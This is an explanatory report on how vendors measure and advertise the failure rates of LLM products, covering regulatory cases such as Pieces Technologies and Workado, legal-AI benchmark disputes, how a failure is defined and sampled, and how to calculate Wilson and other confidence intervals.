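Senders in the experiment could not lie, but buyers in a real market have to trust a published failure rate or test the product themselves. Two vendors who both publish a rate of 5% may also have counted different things. Laws against deceptive advertising are supposed to make such claims more trustworthy. Two American cases show how regulators have applied these laws to accuracy figures for AI products.

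Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold software similar to the claims product that drafted summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold. At that rate, fewer than 54 of the 5.4 million summaries would contain a severe hallucination. Experts would have to check hundreds of thousands of summaries to support such a claim.

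In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The announcement did not include the state's own estimate of the rate.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". It also objected that the announcement raised doubts about safety, which the agreement never mentioned, and pointed out that the industry had no common scale for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether the figure was true.

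WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) sets out the terms:

- When Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- Pieces must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its testing and monitoring methods, or the meaning of its metrics.
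- It must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the products are for, and what limitations and risks it knows about or could reasonably discover. It must also warn them about misuses that make errors or harm more likely.

The agreement lasts five years, although WilmerHale describes the ban on misrepresentation as permanent. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end the agreement after one year. The state will check compliance periodically, according to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024). Pieces paid no penalty, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation.

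### Workado and the 98% claim

Workado sold a tool that classifies text as written by a person or an AI, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

The FTC's explanation for the gap concerns the operational profile. Workado said it had built the tool on a range of texts, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that this made it better suited to ordinary users. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing effectively. A detector could do very well on student essays and still be nearly useless on blog posts, so even a measured accuracy figure can mislead if it is published without the kind of text it applies to.

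The FTC later finalized its order, which bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports for four years. The FTC announced no fine with the original settlement, but each violation of a final order can cost a company up to $53,088.

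### Do these cases deter false numbers or all numbers?

Neither settlement requires the company to publish a failure rate. Pieces must explain any metrics it advertises, and Workado must have evidence for any claims it makes. Both companies can comply by removing the numbers from their advertising. A cautious lawyer at another company might also advise against advertising numbers, because a regulator can test a claim of 98% accuracy more easily than it can disprove a phrase like "industry-leading quality".

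Vague praise also carries some legal risk, since Texas objected to the description of Pieces's products as "highly accurate" too. The settlement gives honest companies a fairly clear way to publish a number they can defend. They can either define the metric and explain the calculation, or pay an auditor. The claims vendor could already take the first option by publishing its 20 failures in 400 summaries, along with a written definition of failure and a description of how the experts checked.

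The dispute over Pieces's figure is still a reason for some caution. The company said it had used an independently developed scale for grading severity. If that is true, a vendor can use a documented method and still face an investigation and damaging publicity. But an extreme claim like 1 in 100,000 is much more likely to attract such attention than a claim of 5%.

Federal policy in 2026 poses little threat to a company that publishes an honest failure rate. On 1 July, the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that, under the statement, incorrect outputs are not necessarily a legal problem in themselves, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely they are. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with a 2023 warning from the US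 consumer finance regulator about the harm that unreliable chatbots could do. Under the FTC's approach, disclosing a 5% failure rate is not an admission of deception, but a vendor that claims 1% without evidence risks breaking the law.

The FTC has also become less willing to restrict AI tools merely because people might misuse them. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing service that customers could use to generate fake reviews. It has continued to pursue companies that make false claims about their products:

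- The FTC (2026) finalised orders in August against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which must pay a total of $930,000. They had advertised an AI service that supposedly chose ads by listening to conversations near people's smart devices. DiResta reports that, according to the FTC, the firms were in fact reselling email lists.
- The case against Air AI concerned promises about earnings and refunds, along with unsupported claims about how well its products performed. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment.

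These cases involve products that alledgedly did not work as described or promises of income that did not come true, so they are not direct precedents for a dispute over a failure rate. Sayyed (2026), commenting on the FTC's proposal on behalf of the think tank TechFreedom, lists more relevant cases about claims that Workado, DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv Technologies made about AI performance.

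Selling to insurers doesn't exempt the claims vendor from FTC enforcement. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that many of the FTC's recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, and that the same standards of evidence apply. Investors have also filed lawsuits over exaggerated AI claims. The advertising industry's own review body has criticised productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements, and demonstrations that imply performance the product can't consistently deliver.

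On balance, the cases should deter companies from publishing unsupported numbers and give them little reason to fear publishing well-supported ones. In practice, the cases may still discourage both, because even a careful number carries a small risk under these rules, which a company can avoid by publishing nothing. Other laws and contracts can require disclosure, but advertising law on its own mostly lets companies stay silent.

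### Leaving the comparison: legal research

Independent testing could solve the verification problem without a regulator. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tried this for lawyers' software. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and vendors agreed to have their products tested. Several of the largest vendors then stayed out of the published results.

| Vendor | February 2025 report | October 2025 report on legal research | Reason given for absence |
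|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | Withdrew | Did not opt in | February: a product upgrade had made the results out of date. October: none |
| Thomson Reuters | Took part in four tasks | Did not opt in | None |
| vLex | Took part | Withdrew before publication | The benchmark did not suit enterprise AI tools |

LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study* lists LexisNexis among the vendors collaborating on the first study. LexisNexis withdrew, saying that the addition of a new assistant to its product had "rendered the benchmarking analysis out-of-date and inaccurate", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) is the source for the October absences and any reasons given for them.

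The October study, reported in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Each product answered about 200 questions on American law, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. The products' overall scores, which combined accuracy with the quality of sources and presentation, ranged from 74% to 78%. Practising lawyers who worked without generative AI scored 69%.

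The vendors' explanations have some merit. Vals AI collected the answers in July and published in October, and products can change a lot in three months. It also sent each question as a single prompt, without follow-ups or the products' special workflows, which supports vLex's complaint about fit. But as Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out, the delay was the same for every vendor, and a company that sells legal research should be able to answer legal research questions well.

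Artificial Lawyer suggests that big brands also have more to lose, even if they score just 1% below a small rival. An error margin would have made that risk easier to manage. With about 200 questions, chance alone could move each score by up to about six points in either direction, so a one-point gap would be weak evidence that one product was better. A headline that ranks products by a single percentage makes the gap look real, which gives the market leader a reason not to take part.

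Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's explicit approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. It may have had to offer those terms to get anyone to take part, but they bias the published results because a vendor that expects a poor score can leave. Readers therefore can't treat the four products in the October report as typical of the market or conclude that the absent ones were worse. Thomson Reuters, which was absent in October, had averaged 79.5% in February on the four tasks it entered, with the top score for summarising documents.

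Alexi, one of the smaller vendors, did what the unravelling argument predicts. When it announced the results, it advertised its own performance and noted that many well-known legal technology companies had chosen not to participate (Alexi, 2025), which invites customers to think less of those companies. However, the large vendors already had most of the customers, so they could tolerate the implied criticism.

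Some software licences also forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's permission. Programmers call such terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. It is unclear how common they are in contracts for LLM products. A buyer who plans to share its own measurements should check for such a clause before signing. Vendors also control testers' access to their products. When Vals AI discovered a faulty question near the end of its October study, it couldn't run a corrected version because the vendors had already cut off its access.

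### The case for holding back

Some reasons for not publishing a failure rate apply even to a vendor with nothing to hide. The rate goes out of date, and it can mislead customers whose work differs from what the vendor tested. These are good arguments against publishing a percentage alone, but a vendor can address them by stating the date, the version and the kinds of claims the figure covers.

The risk that a vendor will lose sales by being candid is harder to deal with. Suppose the claims vendor counts every misspelt street name as a failure, while a rival counts only wrong payout limits. The rival could publish a lower failure rate even if its summaries were worse, and the more thorough vendor would lose sales. A competitor that publishes nothing might do better still, if buyers are as trusting as the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment. No vendor can solve this alone, because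 the whole market needs to use the same definition of failure.

Large customers can do a lot to create a common reporting standard. An insurer that wants to buy claims software could ask every bidder to test its product on the same 400 files and report failures under the same definition. The results would be comparable, the bidders could not claim that the test was unsuitable for their customers, and the insurer could treat a refusal as a bad sign. The shared test would also save the insurer work. Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI told Artificial Lawyer that law firms suffer from "pilot fatigue" because trying out so many products in detail is exhausting.

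Some vendors may already give customers reliability figures under confidentiality agreements. That would help the insurer that receives them, but not smaller buyers with less bargaining power or the claimants whose payouts depend on the summaries.

### Consultants and staff

People who use LLM products to do work for others have similar reasons not to disclose errors. A consultant who drafts a market study with an LLM learns how often it was wrong while correcting the draft, but the client sees only the finished study. If the consultant reported 30 false statements in the draft, the client might wonder how many remained and why it was paying expert rates for machine-written text. A competitor who reported nothing would look more careful. The client also can't tell whether a consultant who reports nothing counted the errors, so Dye's argument applies too.

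Employees can also have reasons not to report errors. In the invented insurance company, a claims handler who logs every faulty summary gets through fewer claims than a colleague who corrects them without comment. A manager who chose the product may not welcome the log, and it could reveal that the handler approved similar summaries in the past. But a handler who fears being replaced by the software has a reason to record every mistake it makes. Either way, the log may not be an accurate count.

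Outsiders mostly see the errors that somebody else caught. In October 2025, Vals AI cited more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which people had used AI to prepare court documents that contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. That number doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people prepared with AI, how many false citations they removed before filing, or how many went unnoticed. Law firms and insurers could collect much better figures from their own staff, but only if employees can report the software's mistakes without it counting against them.

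## Defining a failure and drawing a sample

A tester can change a product's measured failure rate just by counting differently. The tester therefore has to write down, before seeing any results, what counts as a failure, what unit to count and which outputs to check.

A dispute over legal research software shows how much these choices matter. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products that retrieve legal documents and have an LLM write an answer from them: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. These rates are out of date, since the tests ran from March to May 2024, but the arguments about them apply to any product.

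### Writing the definition

In ordinary software, a failure is a departure from the specification. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that LLMs have no such specification, so any reliability figure depends on the scoring criteria used. Someone still has to write a specification for a product with one job, although that is easier than writing one for a general model.

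Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support what it said. The vendors used narrower definitions. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues note that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard. When asked about notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided.

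LexisNexis replied that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The wider definition is more useful to a lawyer who wants to rely on the answer. Even Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, largely accepted it in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024). He prefers the word "errors" because customers also care about real cases that are wrong for the question.

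*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of failure, based on whether the cited authority supports each important statement exactly as worded. An answer that states a 30-day deadline without qualification and cites a relevant federal rule would fail, because the rule doesn't apply that generally.

The word "grounded" also needs a definition. Magesh and colleagues required an answer to rest on the right law, whereas the usual test in computer science is only whether it rests on the documents the model received. If the claims product is given last year's policy and summarises it accurately, it passes the usual test but still misleads the handler.

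In the invented claims example, the vendor writes that a summary fails if it does any of the following:

- contradicts the claim file or the policy in force on the date of loss
- omits an item on a fixed list, such as the payout limit or an exclusion that might apply
- refers to a page that doesn't support the statement

### Choosing the unit

Failures can be counted per factual statement, answer, document, completed task or customer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured the same answers in two ways. One of the eight systems it tested combined GPT-5 with a keyword search and answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. On average, 1.5% of the statements in an answer were unsupported or contradicted by the evidence, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one such statement.

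The difference arises because the answers averaged about 18 statements each. If each statement had an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 18 would be 1 − 0.985^18, or about 24%. The measured 20.1% is a little lower, as we'd expect if errors cluster in certain answers. Length may also have contributed to Westlaw's 33%, the highest rate among the three legal products in the 2024 study. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

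Das and colleagues also tried a strict definition that counted only contradicted statements, which lowered the same system's share of faulty answers to 10.7%. A system that paired GPT-5 with a different search method went from second worst of the eight (36.2%) to best (5.3%). The strict figures may be unreliable, because for several systems they are higher than the broad ones, which shouldn't happen if contradictions are a subset of all faults.

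The most useful unit to count is usually whatever the user relies on. A claims handler relies on the whole summary, and one wrong payout limit can spoil it, so the vendor counts summaries. Counting customers would instead measure how many insurers were affected. With ten summaries from each of 40 insurers, 20 failures could have affected as few as two insurers or as many as 20.

### Severity, refusals and crashes

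Dahn calls a single error percentage "overly simplistic" and sorts errors into three classes: a wrong reference in a correct answer, a wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer, and an entirely wrong answer. He considers the risk of harm low for the first two, because lawyers who read the cited cases will notice the problem. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real but misleading citation may be more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot.

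They disagree mainly about whether lawyers check the AI's output. Some don't. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes court filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It is safer to grade a failure by the harm it would do if nobody caught it, and to measure separately how often people catch it.

The claims vendor calls a failure severe if it would change whether or how much the insurer pays when the handler relies on the summary. Of the 20 failures, two are severe: one summary gives the wrong payout limit, and another omits an exclusion that applies to the loss. The overall failure rate is 5% and the severe failure rate is 0.5%, although two cases are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

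The vendor also needs a rule for outputs that are neither right nor wrong. Magesh and colleagues classed refusals, and correct answers without citations, as "incomplete". They counted a partial answer as correct if everything in it was true. The table shows how the treatment of incomplete answers changes the results. Its last two columns are calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

| Product (2024 version) | Hallucinated, as a share of all answers | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Hallucinated or incomplete, as a share of all answers |
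|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 21% | 35% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 17% | about 45% | about 80% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the first column only because 62% of its answers were incomplete. A product that refused every question would score 0% in that column. Reporting correct, incomplete and wrong answers separately prevents a vendor from lowering its failure rate by making the product refuse more often.

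The definition of a failure also needs a rule for retries. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of programming tasks, it solved 47.1% in one attempt and 49.4% in at least one of three attempts. The three-attempt rate suits a product that can test its own attempts and discard the bad ones, but a claims handler who sees one summary needs the rate for one attempt.

Crashes are easy to miss in the count because a crashed job leaves no summary to grade. The claims vendor avoids this by sampling from the log of submitted files instead of the folder of finished summaries. All 400 files in this sample had produced a summary.

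*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing a study's objectives and outcome measures in a written protocol beforehand. Without one, the claims vendor could look at its 20 failures, decide that six are only spelling mistakes, and report 14 in 400, or 3.5%. Excluding spelling mistakes may be reasonable, but a vendor that decides after seeing the results will be tempted to choose the rule that gives the lower rate.

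### Why the choice of questions mattered

Magesh and colleagues registered their questions publicly before testing. There were 202:

- 80 on general legal research, including questions adapted from practice bar exams
- 70 on matters that vary by court or had recently changed
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels

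The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters complained that this was the wrong product for the questions, and the researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared that 90% with the 42% accuracy the researchers measured.

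Part of this gap may come from definitions. If the company counted as accurate every answer that Magesh and colleagues called incomplete, the tool's accuracy would rise from 42% to 67%. The remaining 23 points would have to come from other differences in grading or from the questions. Suppose the tool was wrong on 33% of difficult questions and 5% of routine ones, and routine questions made up 80% of real use. It would then be wrong 10.6% of the time overall (0.2 × 33% + 0.8 × 5%), so the company and the study could both have been roughly right.

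However, the oddest questions don't explain the gap. The tools were most accurate on these false-premise questions, so removing them would have lowered the tools' scores. Hallucination rates were also high for general legal research, although that category included bar exam questions, which lawyers probably don't often enter into Westlaw.

Magesh and colleagues wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination in legal AI tools, and difficult questions are a fair way to do that. They say they did not intend their figure as an unbiased estimate of how often the tools hallucinate in real use. Only the vendors knew what lawyers were asking. According to Dahn, customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions to the Westlaw tool by August 2024. Thomson Reuters could therefore have drawn a random sample and published the results with its grading rules.

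Later tests don't establish the current rates. LexisNexis released a new version of its product in late April 2024, as the first round of testing was ending. For the October 2025 report in which AI products outscored lawyers, Vals AI used the types of questions private practices typically handle and counted an answer as accurate only if it had no incorrect elements. The products, questions and definition all differed from those in the 2024 study, so comparing the results can't show how much the tools improved.

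### The operational profile

Software reliability engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that software will run without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. They describe the environment with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in real use. The same software can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another because they use it for different things.

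Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this idea to LLMs in a method called HIP-LLM. The tester sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. Test results give a success rate for each subdomain. The method averages these rates, weighting each by its subdomain's share of real use, to get a rate for the domain, then combines the domains in the same way. It also uses results from one subdomain to help estimate the rates for related ones. The tester's prior beliefs are entered as ranges, so the final estimate is also a range.

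In their data, GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of yes/no questions about short passages, but only 55% of questions from a school reading test. If the school questions made up 10% of a customer's work and the yes/no questions made up the rest, GPT-4o would fail on about 13% of tasks. If the school questions made up 90%, it would fail on about 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so its failure rate would rise only from about 11% to 15%. GPT-4o's 55% is suspicious, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same test, but the calculation is the same whatever the true score is.

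The profile should cover users as well as tasks. Das and colleagues found that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those typical of civil officers or ordinary citizens. A vendor that tests its product only with experts may therefore publish a lower hallucination rate than the public would see.

HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance that a run of tasks will have no failures. If each summary has an independent 5% chance of failure, a handler who reads 20 summaries has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no failures. The method assumes that each task starts afresh, so it doesn't suit agents that carry information from one task to the next.

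Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest building a profile by collecting usage logs, assigning each task to a category and converting the category counts to probabilities. The vendor would repeat this as use changes. They had no such logs, so they used the sizes of public benchmarks instead. Their paper therefore demonstrates the calculation but doesn't measure any real product's reliability.

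### Random samples, stratified samples and hard tests

In a simple random sample of real use, every task has the same chance of selection. The sample therefore follows the operational profile, apart from chance variation, and its failure rate estimates the rate that users experience. However, rare tasks may hardly appear. If one claim in 200 involves a flood, a random sample of 400 claims will contain about two flood claims.

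A stratified sample solves this by dividing the tasks into groups and drawing randomly from each. It can also be used to estimate the failure rate for users, provided the tester weights each group by its share of real use. The claims vendor's sample is stratified by insurer, with ten summaries drawn at random from each of 40. The simple average of 5% gives every insurer equal weight, which is right here because they all send about the same number of files. If one insurer sent half of all files, its ten summaries would need half of the total weight.

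The vendor can use the same weighting to estimate the rate for a new customer. Suppose the 400 summaries include 300 motor claims and 100 storm claims, and half of the new customer's claims are for storm damage.

| Type of claim | Failures in the sample | Failure rate | Share of the new customer's claims | Contribution to its failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 9 of 300 | 3% | 50% | 1.5 points |
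| Storm | 11 of 100 | 11% | 50% | 5.5 points |
| All | 20 of 400 | 5% | 100% | 7% |

The new customer should expect about 7% of its summaries to fail, even though the vendor's published rate of 5% is correct. For an insurer with only 10% storm claims, the estimate would be 3.8%. Weighting works only if the new customer's storm claims resemble those in the sample, and it cannot produce a failure rate for flood claims if the sample contains none. The estimate for storm claims is also based on only 100 summaries, so it has a wider error margin than the overall rate.

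A hard test set contains tasks chosen because the product might fail on them. It finds faults efficiently, and it can disprove a claim that a product never fails. But it can't give a failure rate for users unless the tester knows how often such tasks occur and also tests the easier ones. The claims vendor might collect 50 badly scanned files and find failures in 15 of their summaries. That 30% would help its engineers, but a buyer would misread it as the product's failure rate.

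### How the count goes wrong

The easiest sample to collect is often a poor one. A vendor might use its demonstration files, or files from one friendly customer. Comparing the sample with the usage log can reveal that whole months, insurers or types of claim are missing. A figure from one kind of material can be badly misleading, as with Workado's AI detector, which the FTC alleged worked well only on academic text. For medical studies that use real cases, McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive cases, so that the sample includes ambiguous patients as well as textbook ones. They also advise testing at hospitals other than the one where the system was developed.

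Counting only the errors that people report usually gives a rate that is far too low. If handlers reported 60 faults in 20,000 summaries, the apparent failure rate would be 0.3%, even if experts would find faults in 5% of them. One warning sign is a rate that jumps when the vendor adds a reporting button or reminds staff to use it. Public lists of AI errors in court documents have the same weakness. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a tracker that had reached 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, but the growth may reflect more use of AI or more vigilant judges rather than a higher failure rate.

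Vendors can also shrink a failure rate by enlarging the denominator. Suppose each of the 400 summaries contains 20 facts, and the 20 failed summaries contain 24 wrong facts in total. The vendor could then advertise that 99.7% of facts are correct, which would be true but hide that one summary in 20 fails. Padding the sample with easy cases has a similar effect. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Readers can catch this by looking for a percentage that doesn't name its unit, or a denominator much larger than the number of tasks.

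A test also loses its value if the vendor has tuned the product on it. The claims vendor might find 20 failures, adjust its prompt until 18 disappear, and report 2 in 400. Some of the improvement may be real, but some may apply only to those files. The same problem arises if the vendor chooses the test files after tuning and leaves out those the product still gets wrong. In both cases, the failure rate on newly drawn files will probably be higher than the published one, and the vendor will have no dated protocol showing that it chose the test beforehand.

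To guard against this, Magesh and colleagues registered their questions and listed the few they reworded afterwards. Leaving those out made no substantial difference. They also withheld a random half of their data from publication so that future tests could use questions that vendors and their models had not seen. The claims vendor can do something similar by tuning the product on its 400 files and then drawing a new sample to measure the rate it publishes.

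## Calculating the error margin

Once experts have counted the failures in a sample, the vendor can calculate how far chance alone may have moved the measured rate. A common starting point for language models is the advice in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends that testers:

- report a standard error with every score
- use a larger, "clustered" standard error when questions come in related groups
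- compare two models question by question
- check in advance whether the test is large enough to detect the difference they care about

Later researchers accept most of this, but some reject Miller's basic formula for small samples. The formula also works badly when failures are rare, as they should be in a good product.

### The standard error

Write 1 for a summary that fails and 0 for one that doesn't, and let p be the true failure rate. A result differs from p by 1 − p if the summary fails, which has probability p, and by p if it doesn't, which has probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, called the variance, is therefore:

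p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of failures in n summaries has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that, and it describes how much the rate typically varies from one sample to the next. Nobody knows p, so the tester uses the measured rate instead, written p̂ ("p-hat"):

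standard error = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

In the invented claims example, 20 failures in 400 summaries give √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points.

According to the central limit theorem, the rates measured in many large samples follow a bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The simple 95% interval, also called the Wald interval, is therefore p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the claims product it runs from 2.9% to 7.1%.

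Readers of a chart should check how many standard errors its error bars represent. Arawjo (2026) reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI labs usually draw bars one standard error long on each side, often without a label. Such a bar shows only about a 68% confidence interval. For the claims product, it would run from 3.9% to 6.1%, which makes the measurement look about twice as precise as a 95% interval does.

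### Where the simple interval fails

Two of the 20 failures were severe, which is 0.5% of the 400 summaries. The simple interval for this rate runs from −0.2% to 1.2%, although a failure rate can't be negative. If the experts had found no severe failures, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though a sample of 400 summaries can't prove that severe failures never happen.

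The "95%" interval also contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. Suppose the true rate of severe failures is 0.5%. About 13% of samples of 400 would then contain no severe failures, and each would give a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. Across all possible samples, the interval would contain the true rate only about 86% of the time. Even with a sample as large as 400, the normal curve poorly describes a count that is usually 0, 1, 2 or 3.

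Statisticians have known for decades that the Wald interval's coverage is unreliable. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which an interval contains the true value. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) called the Wald interval's coverage "chaotic" and concluded that common textbook rules about when the interval is safe to use "cannot be trusted".

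In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) made the same objection to Miller's approach for language models. They simulated 80,000 test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, using true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on average, but the method does worse when the true accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a product's true failure rate is 5%, the interval from a test of 100 summaries will contain that rate about 88% of the time.

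Some testers avoid the normal curve by bootstrapping. They draw thousands of new samples at random from their own results, allowing repeats, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares bootstrapping with other methods, work done while developing evalstats, a free statistics program for AI tests. The pass/fail simulations used samples of up to 100 items, with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results.

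| Method for a 95% interval | Average coverage, simulated data | Worst coverage, simulated data | Average coverage, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (Wald) | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The bootstrap does no better than the simple interval because it only reuses what is in the sample. If a product fails 2% of the time, 74% of samples of 15 contain no failures, and neither does any bootstrap resample of them. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

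### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. The simple method calculates one standard error from the measured rate and uses it in both directions. Wilson's method tests each possible true rate p with the standard error that p itself would produce, and keeps p if the measured rate is within z of those standard errors:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p) / n

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and solving it gives the two limits:

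( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

- p̂ is the measured failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by n.
- n is the number of independent outputs that the experts checked.
- z sets the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%.
- The minus sign gives the lower limit and the plus sign gives the upper one.

For the claims product, p̂ is 0.05, n is 400 and z² is 3.84. The part before the ± sign is 0.0548, the part after it is 0.0219 and the divisor is 1.0096. The limits are therefore (0.0548 − 0.0219)/1.0096 and (0.0548 + 0.0219)/1.0096, or 3.3% and 7.6%.

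We can check the upper limit of 7.6%. If that were the true rate, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and 1.96 times that is 2.6 points, which is the difference between 7.6% and the measured 5%. At the lower limit, the standard error is only 0.9 points, so the interval extends less far below 5% than above it.

For the two severe failures, the same formula gives a range of about 0.1% to 1.8%. The vendor can say that severe failures are probably rarer than 2 in 100, but the true rate could be more than three times the measured 0.5%.

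Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts from the assumption that every true rate is equally plausible, then updates it with the data. For the claims product, the Bayesian interval is also 3.3% to 7.6%. Under that starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range.

Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that the simple interval works for thousands of independent questions, so their dispute is narrower than their paper's title suggests. With 200 failures in 4,000 summaries, the simple and Wilson limits differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. The Wilson interval takes no extra work to calculate, so a vendor may as well use it for samples of every size. The main exception is when a contract or rule requires at least 95% coverage in every case. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees that, but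 it is usually wider than necessary.

### When the experts find no failures

A vendor that finds no failures can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the "rule of three". If none of the 400 summaries had contained a severe failure, the vendor could have said with 95% confidence that the severe failure rate was below 3/400, or 0.75%.

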